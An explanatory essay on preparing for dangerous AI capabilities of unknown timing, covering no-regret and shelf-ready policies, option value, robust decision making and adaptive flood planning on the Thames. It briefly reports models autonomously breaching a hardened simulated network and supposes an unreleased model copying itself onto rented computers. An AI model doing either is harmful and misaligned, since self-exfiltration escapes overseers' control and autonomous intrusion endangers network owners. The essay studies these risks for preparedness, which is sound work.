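# No-regret measures and shelf-ready policies for dangerous AI capabilities whose arrival date is unknown

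## Preparing when the arrival date is unknown

No-regret measures and shelf-ready policies are two ways of preparing for a danger whose arrival date is unknown. A no-regret measure produces a net benefit in every future the planner considers, so there is no reason to delay it. A low-regret measure produces a small net loss in some of those futures. A shelf-ready policy is a law, order, agreement or plan prepared in advance and held until a stated event calls for it. Governments and AI companies have taken up both ideas because they expect AI models to gain dangerous capabilities but cannot say when each will arrive.

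A dangerous capability is one that would let a model's user, or the model alone, do grave harm that used to require rare expertise or a large organisation. The usual examples are cyberattacks and help with building biological weapons, and the two are at different stages.

AI hacking ability is already here, and it came faster than specialists expected. In March 2025, Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 405* (2025) described a Google DeepMind test of 50 hacking challenges. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them and none of the 12 hard ones. Twenty months later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It reported that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, in every completed run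 without human help. The network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of what a member of the public could get the models to do. Flash was also one of Google's lighter models, so the comparison with 2025 is rough. Still, the institute had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

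Dangerous AI capabilities involving biological weapons are still ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber ones, but gave no date.

### How far the forecasts differ

Most published forecasts estimate when AI will match or pass human experts in every field, not just in hacking or biology. In November 2026 informed people still disagreed widely about that date, and some were revising their estimates quickly. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Patel's view had changed because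 of AI's fast progress in mathematics and evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research.

Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate on the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, which in turn produces better AI systems. The speakers were Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They differ mainly over whether better AI can keep making progress with a fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks it probably can, while Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, finds the evidence too weak for much confidence. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano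 is more alarmed than either. He sees a one in three chance, if nothing slows development, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since companies miss targets, but it shows what one leading developer is planning for.

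Formal forecasting methods have not resolved the disagreement about arrival dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compared them at the start of the year. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years sooner than the previous survey. The same respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116. Differing definitions explain some of this spread, and the wording of a question alone can move an answer by ten to fifteen years. But people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, also reach very different conclusions.

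Planners call this deep uncertainty. Experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the possible futures, so it is unsafe to plan only for the most likely one. AI skills also advance at different rates, and a model can become an expert hacker well before any model meets a definition of general intelligence. Someone who treated the survey's date of 2047 as the deadline to prepare for AI cyberattacks would have been about twenty years too late.

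### Lead time and warning time

The flood service can give a household beside a river two days' notice of high water. Watertight doors take six weeks to fit, while sandbags take an afternoon to fill if the bags are already in the garage. These are the measures' lead times, the time from the decision to act until a measure works in practice. The two days are the warning time, the time from a recognised sign of danger until the household needs protection. A measure can wait for the warning only if its lead time is shorter than the warning time. So the family has to order the doors in dry weather, without any particular evidence of a flood, but can leave filling the sandbags until the forecast. The forecast then serves as a trigger, which is the evidence or event, fixed in advance, that puts a prepared measure into effect.

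The family may also know that the river floods once in twenty years on average, but even if that figure is accurate, they can't use it to work out which month to call the builder.

Forecasts of AI have the same defect. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning without a date, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's probabilities from earlier in 2026 for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028 and the median was 2030, while the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. By US presidential term, Kokotajlo gave 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. If a government needs four years to build a competent testing agency and starts in 2026, it will be ready in the median year and has an even chance of being late.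 If it waits for the next president to take office in January 2029, the chance of being late is 63%. Those odds hold even if the forecast is flawless, and somebody still has to decide how much risk is tolerable, which depends on the harm that lateness would do. The forecast can also change, and by November Kokotajlo had raised his probability for much the same event before 2029 from 28% to more than 50%.

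Lead times in AI policy range from days to years. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI saw preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, a level the company had already defined in its safety framework. It required staff to run the model in more secure environments, and OpenAI says the computing power going to Astra-class experiments had fallen by 59% within a week. Public institutions are slower. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers "takes years". Amodei observes that AI can go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years that the US Congress can need to pass a law.

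### Planning for the whole range of dates

Ord concludes in the Forethought essay that planners should prepare for the full range of possible arrival dates instead of asking whether people with short or long timelines are right. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Reducing such a view to one number misleads, because officials who hear "four years" will take it to mean between three and five.

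Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor would make this mistake if he heard that the volcano next to his town had a 20% chance of erupting next year and carried on as before because it might credibly not erupt. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably not happen until events are under way and only the bluntest responses are left.

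Ord recommends a portfolio that leans towards early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, but includes some slow projects. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same arithmetic applies to training specialists or founding an institution. Plans for late arrival also should not depend on present circumstances, since by 2035 the president, the leading companies and the core technology may all be different.

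One commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum post, *broad timelines*, agreed with much of this but thought that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. The commenter argued that early arrival is more dangerous and that it is easier to aim work at a world that still resembles the present one. This disagreement is mainly about how individuals should spend their careers. There is less disagreement about governments, because Ord also thinks that they hedge too little against early arrival.

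No-regret measures and shelf-ready policies draw on fields that have faced this problem for longer. The term "no-regret" comes from climate policy, and the practice behind "shelf-ready" comes from crisis planning. Climate planners who did not know how much the climate would change looked for steps that pay for themselves whether or not droughts come, such as repairing leaky water mains. Defence staffs draw up a response to a possible war even while they disagree about how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts in the same way. RAND's centre for the study of advanced AI combines the two ideas. Its researchers ask which "no regret" investments would benefit societies even if no new risk appears, and they commonly find, according to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, that the tools and plans for a crisis have to exist long before it.

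### The adviser's dilemma

No-regret measures may not be enough if powerful AI arrives soon. In a March 2025 newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, and worried that it might come as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Yet everything Clark had recommended was useful on any timeline: independent testing of AI models, better monitoring of the economy, investment in chip factories and power stations, and stronger security at the leading AI companies. Clark thought these measures would "almost certainly not" be enough if the short timelines were right.

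Clark named three measures that might be enough but that people would regret if AI came late. Extreme security at AI companies would make life miserable for their staff, slow the technology down and perhaps provoke a backlash in which the companies dropped the security measures. Mandatory pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model for dangerous capabilities before its release, would add cost and friction, and Clark expected resistance like that against SB 1047, a California safety bill, the year before. Dramatic public demonstrations of misuse might win over politicians, but they could also give criminals ideas, or lead the public to ignore later warnings if nothing happened.

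A no-regret measure must be worth having even if the danger is decades away, which excludes measures that are worth having only if the danger is close. Security, for example, appears on both of Clark's lists, at moderate strength on one and extreme strength on the other. An adviser who recommends only no-regret measures therefore does too little to prepare for early arrival, regardless of when that adviser expects the danger to arrive.

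Clark left the question open, and Anthropic's public position changed the following year. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that measures to preserve options and improve visibility "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block their release. One of Clark's regrettable measures had become the stated policy of Clark's own company within fifteen months. This does not prove that a mandate in 2025 would have been wise. Amodei defends the wait by arguing that rules written before the risks took shape could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. But Amodei also judges policymakers' early steps to be at least a year behind the technology, which is a long delay when AI models can beat the hardest hacking test months after it is built.

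### Three broad answers

Some people would leave AI to the market, with governments enforcing existing law and encouraging voluntary standards. They argue that early regulation of new technologies has often done more harm than good, as it arguably did with nuclear power. Winter and Bullock reply that nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and that governments would eventually intervene if an AI had comparable military importance.

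A second school would regulate early as a precaution, for instance by licensing only systems their developers can show to be safe. Christiano's call to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up is another example. Critics usually object that governments predict technology badly. In 1992, for example, the US Congress passed a law on home audio taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete.

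The third answer is to build the capacity to act later, an approach that Winter and Bullock favour and call "radical optionality". Governments would hold back from heavy rules for now and spend freely on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. If the shortest forecasts are right, however, dangerous capabilities may arrive before the institutions are ready. Shelf-ready policies are one way to reduce that risk. A legislature could draft and debate a mandatory testing law today, and AI companies would bear its costs only after a specified trigger had occurred. Governments that take this approach have to decide which measures to adopt now, which to prepare and hold, and which to leave alone.

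## Deciding what to do now, what to draft and what to leave

Instead of fitting its watertight doors now or relying on sandbags, the household beside the river can buy the doors in spring and keep them in the shed. Making the doors takes most of the six weeks, so the family can then hang them in an afternoon when the flood warning comes.

Drafting a law ahead of time likewise lets a government do slow work before an emergency. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how much time it saves and how much warning the government will get.

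### The three cases

Let L be a measure's lead time from a standing start, S its shorter lead time once officials have finished the drafting, and W the warning time. Then:

- If W is at least L, waiting is safe. The government can start from nothing when the warning comes and still be ready.
- If W is at least S but less than L, drafting in advance saves the day. A government with a finished draft is in time and one without it is late.
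- If W is less than S, only a measure already in force helps.

The rule is an illustration and does not come from a published method. The figures in the examples below are hypothetical too.

The cases show what shelf work is worth. Let A be the loss that the measure averts if it works in time, and c the cost of preparing the measure and holding it ready. With a long warning the draft makes no difference, because the government could have managed without it. With a very short one it makes no difference either, because even the prepared measure comes too late. The draft earns its cost only in between:

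value of shelf work = A × P(S ≤ W < L) − c

Here P stands for probability. If the danger might not arrive during the years the plan covers, P has to account for that chance as well.

Adopting the measure now protects against every warning shorter than L, but the government and the companies then bear the measure's full cost from the start. Call that cost K:

value of adopting now = A × P(W < L) − K

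Both formulas compare a choice with waiting, which counts as zero. The best class for a measure is the one with the highest value.

To estimate L and S, officials can list every step between the decision and a working measure, then mark the steps they could take early. For a testing law, the full list might include drafting the bill, consulting on it, passing it, hiring staff, and building secure computer rooms. If the slowest step is hiring fifty specialists, S is nearly as long as L, and a finished draft saves almost no time. To shorten S, the government would have to hire some of the specialists early or keep them on contract, which raises c.

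Aid for workers who lose their jobs to AI has a long lead time (L), even though its trigger is easy to see. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government can wait for actual layoffs before paying out, but that setting up the budget, retraining places and benefit systems takes years of legislative and administrative work.

Warning time is harder to estimate. It should be measured from the sign that would lead officials to act, which may come well after the sign that first alarms a specialist. AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but Sarma and colleagues observe that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Delays within the trigger shorten the usable warning further.

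### One law under two kinds of warning

Suppose a government is considering a law that requires outside testing of any AI model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Without preparation, the law would take 30 months to start working. With an agreed bill and testers on standby contracts, it would take six months. If the law works in time, it averts a loss of $10 billion. Preparing it and keeping it ready costs $100 million, while putting it into force today costs $3 billion, mostly from compliance and delayed products.

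Officials disagree about how much warning they will get. Some think the dangerous skill will grow gradually, with each model a little more useful to a weapon-maker than the last. Others expect it to appear suddenly after one large training run.

| | Gradual growth | Sudden appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of less than 6 months' warning | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of 6 to 30 months' warning | 35% | 30% |
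| Chance of 30 months' warning or more | 60% | 10% |
| Value of drafting and holding | $3.4 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Value of adopting now | $1.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Best choice | Draft and hold | Adopt now |

The law, its costs and the harm are the same in both columns. Changing the expected warning is enough to change the decision from keeping the law in draft to passing it now.

Under deep uncertainty nobody can estimate these probabilities with confidence, so it is often better to calculate how high a probability would have to be to change the decision. Adopting this law now costs $2.9 billion more than shelving it, and the extra protection is worth $10 billion if the warning is under six months. Immediate adoption is therefore better if the chance of such a short warning is above 29%, and officials only have to agree on whether it is. Drafting is a much easier decision, because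 it beats doing nothing if the middle case has a chance of more than 1%. The government could safely leave this law undrafted only if it were almost sure of 30 months' notice.

Revisions to real forecasts can move a measure across a threshold like this. Suppose a measure against expert-level AI could not take effect before January 2029 even if it were already drafted. During 2026, Kokotajlo's probability that such AI would arrive before that date rose from 28% to more than 50%. A government that trusted his forecast and faced the costs in the example would have shelved the measure in the spring and adopted it in the autumn.

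The formula is easy to abuse, because a large enough assumed loss can justify almost any law. Raising the averted loss from $10 billion to $1 trillion lowers the threshold for adopting the law now from 29% to 0.29%. Sarma and colleagues make this criticism of the common argument that underpreparing for AI costs more than overpreparing, which, taken to extremes, can justify nearly any level of precautionary spending. A partial remedy is to use the same catastrophe figure for every measure competing for the money, and to estimate how much of that loss each would avert. A testing law that catches one dangerous model in ten averts at most a tenth of the loss.

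### The value of being able to undo a measure

The calculation so far is based on permanent adoption. If a government can easily repeal a measure that proves unnecessary, adopting it early is less risky.

Suppose a government must choose between a permanent licensing statute for AI developers and a one-year order with a sunset clause, which means the order lapses unless the government renews it. The two cost the same in the first year. There is an even chance that the danger is real, and the government will know by the end of that year. If it is real, the statute is worth $100 million in the second year and the order $90 million, because companies invest less in complying with a rule that may lapse. If it is a false alarm, either measure would do $60 million of damage by staying in force. The government would have to keep the statute, but it could let the order lapse for $5 million in winding-up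 costs.

The order is worth $42.5 million, the average of a $90 million gain and a $5 million loss, because no sensible government would renew it after a false alarm. That is more than twice the statute's value of $20 million. An analyst who averages the two outcomes but assumes that whichever measure the government picks will stay would value the order at only $15 million, making the statute look slightly better.

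The difference between $42.5 million and $15 million is the order's option value, the gain from being able to choose again after learning more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea into environmental economics in 1974, and Claude Henry did so independently the same year. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) recounts Arrow and Fisher's example of choosing whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers. Preserving the forest keeps open the option of logging it later, but logging can't be undone, so they concluded that an analyst should reduce the expected benefits of logging to reflect the options it destroys.

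Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the idea a compact form. Applied to the order, it reads:

option value = E[max(keep, drop)] − max(E[keep], E[drop])

E means the expected, or average, value. The first term is the average result if the government learns the truth and then picks the better course, here $42.5 million. The second is the best average result it can get by committing before it learns the truth, here $15 million from keeping the order. Option value is never negative, since a government that chooses later can always do what it would have done anyway. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, had replaced uncertain future benefits with their average and so missed this value.

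Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a parallel theory for business investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and from next year they will sell permanently for either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10% interest rate the factory is worth $300 more than it costs, so the standard advice is to build. But a firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price rises, has an opportunity worth $386 today, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. If the factory costs less than about $642, the firm should build at once, because the year of sales it would lose by waiting outweighs the benefit of not having built before a price fall.

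Economists still discuss how the two theories fit together. Fisher shows that their formulas are equivalent, while Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning from the net value of keeping the option open. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the general preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but finds that it fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

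A government gains nothing by delaying a decision if it won't learn anything in the meantime, as *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains. This weakens the case for waiting on AI, since Ord expects the uncertainty about arrival dates to last until events are under way. Officials may still learn other useful things while they wait, such as how much testing costs or whether companies comply with voluntary rules.

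There is little evidence on how large option values are. The few studies the OECD chapter cites reach very different results. In a study of forests in Costa Rica, option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. In a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before they could learn more came to over 75% of what they would pay on average for cleaner water. A government therefore has no standard premium to add to a reversible measure and has to estimate the value case by case.

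### When waiting destroys options

The widget firm loses some sales if it waits a year, but it can still build afterwards, whereas a government that waits may find that irreversible harm has already happened.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs these two kinds of irreversibility against each other. In his example, a $2 billion policy would end a source of pollution at once. Its expected benefits are $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours adopting it. Each ton of pollution now does $20 of damage a year, but after ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30. Waiting to find out which saves the government an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and causes an expected $1.243 billion in extra damage, so waiting is better by $87 million.

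The answer reverses with small changes that make the harm more lasting or the policy cheaper to repeal. The pollution in the example disappears naturally at 2% a year. If that rate is only 1%, acting now wins by $162 million. If it stays at 2% but the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost on repeal, acting now wins by $98 million.

Greater uncertainty about future damage strengthens the case for waiting in this example. If the damage is either nothing or $40 a ton, with the same average as before, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. The severe outcome does not affect the comparison, because in that case the policy is in force after year ten whether or not the government waited. Waiting helps in the mild outcome, and the milder that outcome is, the greater the net benefit of not having spent the money. Uncertainty about AI is therefore not enough on its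 own to show that governments must act at once.

Both examples leave out lead time. Pindyck assumes that pollution stops as soon as the government adopts the policy, and the widget factory is also built instantly. In the three-case rule, this means L is zero, so lead time never makes waiting unsafe. But if a testing law takes 30 months and the severe outcome arrives in six, a government that waits to learn which future it is in will learn too late to act.

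Shelf work can restore some of the value of waiting, because shortening the lead time from L to S lets a government put off the expensive commitment for longer and still act on what it learns. The drafting cost is the price of that option. Sunstein discusses a similar argument by Judge Richard Posner that modest cuts in emissions now buy an option to slow warming later at a lower cost.

Sunstein contrasts two attitudes, "wait and learn" and "act, then learn", and argues that irreversible harm alone does not settle which is right, because acting may also cause irreversible losses. Replacing coal with nuclear power to protect the climate brings lasting risks of its own, and companies cannot recover the money they have spent on cutting emissions. Permanence alone does not justify special caution either, since some permanent losses, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth, are too minor to need a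 national policy.

In AI policy too, both acting and waiting can cause permanent losses. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and some measures no longer work once such models have a dangerous capability. But a strict licensing rule may drive small developers out of business, and repealing it will not bring them back. The case for acting early is therefore strongest when a measure is easy to undo and the harm it targets is hard to undo, as with a short, renewable requirement to test a model before its parameters go public. An expensive permanent rule against a recoverable harm can usually wait, though it may be worth drafting now if it has a long lead time.

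### What counts as regret

Reversible measures differ from no-regret measures. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008) lists them as separate ways to plan for an unknown climate, alongside others such as safety margins and shorter-lived investments. A government may waste money on a measure that is easy to cancel. Repairing a water main is a good investment whether or not the repair can be undone.

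In decision theory, regret is the gap between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best available choice would have yielded there. If V(m, s) is the net benefit of measure m in future s, then:

regret(m, s) = [highest V available in s] − V(m, s)

The policymaker's "no-regret" compares a measure only with doing nothing, so the two meanings can point in opposite directions. Suppose a government can pick one of three courses, with these net benefits in millions of dollars:

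| | Dangerous AI arrives early | Dangerous AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Require companies to report AI incidents | 20 | 3 |
| Require extreme security at AI companies | 70 | −30 |

The reporting rule is a no-regret measure in the policymaker's sense because it gains something in both futures. Its formal regret, however, is $50 million if dangerous AI arrives early, because extreme security would have been worth that much more. Extreme security loses money if dangerous AI arrives late, but its regret in that case is only $33 million. A planner who wanted to minimize the largest possible regret would therefore choose extreme security. These figures illustrate Clark's worry that measures useful on any timeline may be far too weak for a short one. Scoring many measures against many futures takes more than a table of this size.

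A measure has no regret in the formal sense only if it is the best choice in every future, and hardly any measure is. Even the looser standard is hard to meet, because it depends on costs that planners tend to leave out.

Staff time is the easiest to put a number on. The reporting rule gains $3 million in the late future, but if it occupies two specialists whose work elsewhere would have been worth $2 million each, that gain becomes a $1 million loss and the rule is no longer a no-regret measure. Political capital is also scarce. A minister who has one slot for an AI bill this year and uses it for incident reports can't use it for a testing law, and legislators who have just passed one AI law may feel they have dealt with the subject.

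The false reassurance a measure creates can do more harm than its direct expense. According to a summary by CIRES (2015), a research institute at the University of Colorado Boulder, Lisa Dilling and colleagues argued that supposedly no-regret steps to adapt to the climate can unexpectedly leave people more vulnerable. A levee that stops small floods, for example, may encourage people to build where a large flood will reach. An AI testing office could have a similar effect if companies and the public took its approval as proof that a model was safe, when it had checked only for a few known dangers.

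The effects of setting a precedent are even harder to estimate. Once a government has the power to inspect AI models for weapons risks, later officials may use it to look for other things, and foreign governments may demand the same access. There are also harms that nobody can observe directly. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance burdens that favour large companies over start-ups, rules that hamper defensive uses of AI, and research that people never begin.

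Critics can fairly conclude that no measure is completely free of regret. The usual reply is that doing nothing isn't either. In the table, doing nothing has the largest regret of the three courses, $70 million if dangerous AI arrives early. Because every choice fails the strict test, the test is not a reason to prefer inaction. Officials can instead say how much a measure would lose, in which futures and at whose expense. For example, others can check the claim that a measure is "low-regret, costing at most $5 million if the danger never comes."

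It also helps to judge such a measure by the benefits it would bring regardless of when dangerous capabilities arrive. A team that tests AI models for hacking skills will also find ordinary software flaws, and if those findings are worth at least what the team costs, the case for funding it does not depend on any forecast. A team whose only value is in preventing a future catastrophe may still be well worth funding, but that decision relies on a forecast. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish investments that are useful across scenarios from strategies that make sense only on particular timelines, and they ask decision-makers to state which assumptions a strategy depends on.

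These replies are weaker when several measures need the same people. Suppose a country has twelve specialists who can test AI models for biological risks, and ten proposed measures each need three of them. Each measure may be low-regret by itself, but the government can staff only four, and each one it chooses uses specialists who could have worked on the best of the six left out.

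## Testing a list of measures against many possible futures

A government that can staff only four of ten measures has to rank them, and most governments start by ranking the dangers. Officials estimate how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do, then prepare for those with the highest expected harm. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "predict-then-act" and argues that it fails for AI because experts' forecasts differ too much to support a ranking.

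Britain's version of this approach can exclude a danger before anyone has planned for it. The National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. In 2026, it would leave out an AI danger that most experts expected in 2031. Preparing for the most likely scenario can also leave a country poorly prepared for a different one, as happened when Britain planned for influenza and then faced COVID-19.

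In the alternative, "monitor-and-adapt", planners start from the measures. They look for ones that work across many possible futures, agree on which signs to watch, and change the plan when those signs change. US defence planners, financial supervisors and Dutch flood engineers already work this way. Suppose an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it would need to shut the computers down.

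### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described one such method, robust decision making, in a 2003 RAND report. Planners list possible measures, generate a wide range of futures, and find the futures in which each measure fails. They then revise the measures until the remaining failures are tolerable.

In an invented example, a government plans an office to test new AI models for dangerous capabilities. The office will have three teams, each working 48 weeks a year, or 144 team-weeks in all. Nobody knows how many models will need testing or how long each test will take, so the planners try 10, 20, 30 and 40 models a year, and 2, 4, 6 and 8 team-weeks per model. They also consider both the case where companies hand over their models voluntarily and the case where they don't. Combining all of these gives 32 futures.

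The office succeeds if it can test every model. It fails in 22 of the 32 futures. In 16 of those 22, the companies refuse access, so the size of the office makes no difference. In the other six, the companies cooperate but the teams have too much work.

The planners can now revise the plan. Doubling the staff cuts the failures from 22 to 17. Giving the original three teams a legal right of access cuts them to 12. Doing both leaves two, in which 40 models a year need eight team-weeks each. The planners might accept those two, or sign a standby contract with an outside laboratory that starts if the number of models passes 30 a year. A quick automated screen that safely cleared half the models would prevent as many failures as doubling the staff, and might cost less.

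The test shows the planners which weakness to fix first. Without a right of access, most of the money for extra staff would be wasted in half the futures they tried. They could learn this without estimating the chance that companies would refuse access. The 22 failures in 32 futures do not mean a 69% chance of failure, because the planners chose the futures for their variety.

Real studies use a computer model and often thousands of futures. A search program then looks for a few simple conditions that the failures share, such as refused access. The planners wait until then to ask how likely those conditions would have to be to justify a fix.

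### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

A list of robust measures still needs a schedule. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues proposed a way to make one without predicting dates. Each measure works until conditions pass some threshold, such as a certain sea level. Planners map which measures could replace it then and watch for signs that the threshold is getting close. They have to act early enough to have the next measure in place by that point.

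London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, is an early example. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it with partners in 2012. According to the agency's monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the defences protect 1.42 million people. They include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river that staff close against storm tides. As seas rise, storm tides may become too high for the barrier, and staff may have to close it so often that they cannot maintain it properly. The agency has set the limit at an average of 50 closures a year.

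The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the end of the century. The agency could upgrade the existing barrier, with or without four marshland areas to store flood water. It could build a new barrier with a single set of gates downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. Or it could add a second set of gates and locks for ships, at either new site or at the existing barrier. The four options without locks have very similar balances of cost and benefit. A barrier with locks is not worth the expense under current projections of sea level, although the agency expects to need one by 2120 whatever it chooses now.

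The chosen option has to be working by 2070. Design and construction take many years, so the agency plans to choose about 30 years ahead, by 2040. Until it chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option, including sites it may never use, and securing those rights early is a form of shelf work.

Every five years the agency checks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, barrier closures and the number of people and properties at risk. Every ten years it revises the whole plan. If seas are rising faster than expected, it brings forward the deadlines for raising the walls, and if they are rising more slowly, it can push them back. The required heights stay the same. A large enough change can lead the agency to switch to a different option.

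The first full review found that the sea at Southend had risen by 1.4 millimetres a year on average between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the resulting changes:

| | 2012 plan | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream | by 2040 | by 2040 |
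| Planning time for the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Choose the barrier's successor | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Have the successor working | by 2070 | by 2070 |
| Options for the successor | two favoured | all open |

The upstream deadline moved partly because of a better forecast of barrier closures. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes a model that simulates many possible combinations of sea level, tides, storm surges and river flow. The model showed that peaks in the tidal cycle would raise the number of closures in some years.

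The decision on the barrier's successor moved earlier for another reason. London still needed the new defence by 2070, but the agency concluded that planning and approval would take longer than it had allowed. It had also underestimated the planning time for the downstream walls. A government preparing for AI could likewise underestimate its own lead times, even if it monitored the technology well.

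Warning can come too late even for a plan designed to adapt. According to Greenwich Wire (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it is closing more often than they expected. The agency's published guidance gives 2070. If the officials are right and the lead time is still 30 years, the agency has until 2030 to choose a barrier that would be ready by 2060, and would have had to choose by 2020 to have one ready by 2050.

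AI companies use a similar approach in their if-then commitments, which take the form "if a model shows capability X, then safeguard Y must be in place" and set no date. But AI is harder to monitor than sea level, which changes by millimetres a year and which engineers agree on how to measure. AI moves much faster, and Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time, because any single test of AI ability may soon become too easy to be informative.

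### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues applied robust decision making to AI crises in a pilot published in August 2026. Without building a computer simulation, they collected scenarios, listed things a government might need to do, and judged how useful each would be in each scenario.

The scenarios fall into four threat classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class, the team varied three conditions, each with two options. For cyber threats, these were whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts alone or needs a person's approval. The other classes used different conditions, such as whether AI had begun to improve itself or whether the people using it were authorized to use it. Three conditions give eight combinations per class, and when several scenarios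 fitted one combination, the team preferred the more severe. Four classes of eight would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

The team wanted varied scenarios because a list dominated by one kind of threat skews preparations toward that threat. The US government once worked out its emergency needs from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed toward terrorism.

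The team listed 65 response capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment, and designed three yes-or-no gates and two three-point scales to assess them. A capability is applicable if the scenario creates a need for it, deployable if a competent government could improvise it in time, and necessary if the response would fail without it. The effectiveness scale runs from having a negligible effect to changing the course of the crisis. The externalities scale measures side effects, from only financial and operational costs to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger.

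A government can then apply any of five decision rules to the same ratings. A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes:

- No-regret: it is applicable and at least partly effective, without severe side effects.
- Decisive-only: it changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects.
- Do-no-harm: it is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort.
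- Load-bearing: it is at least partly effective and has no substitute.
- Worst-case: it passes the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence.

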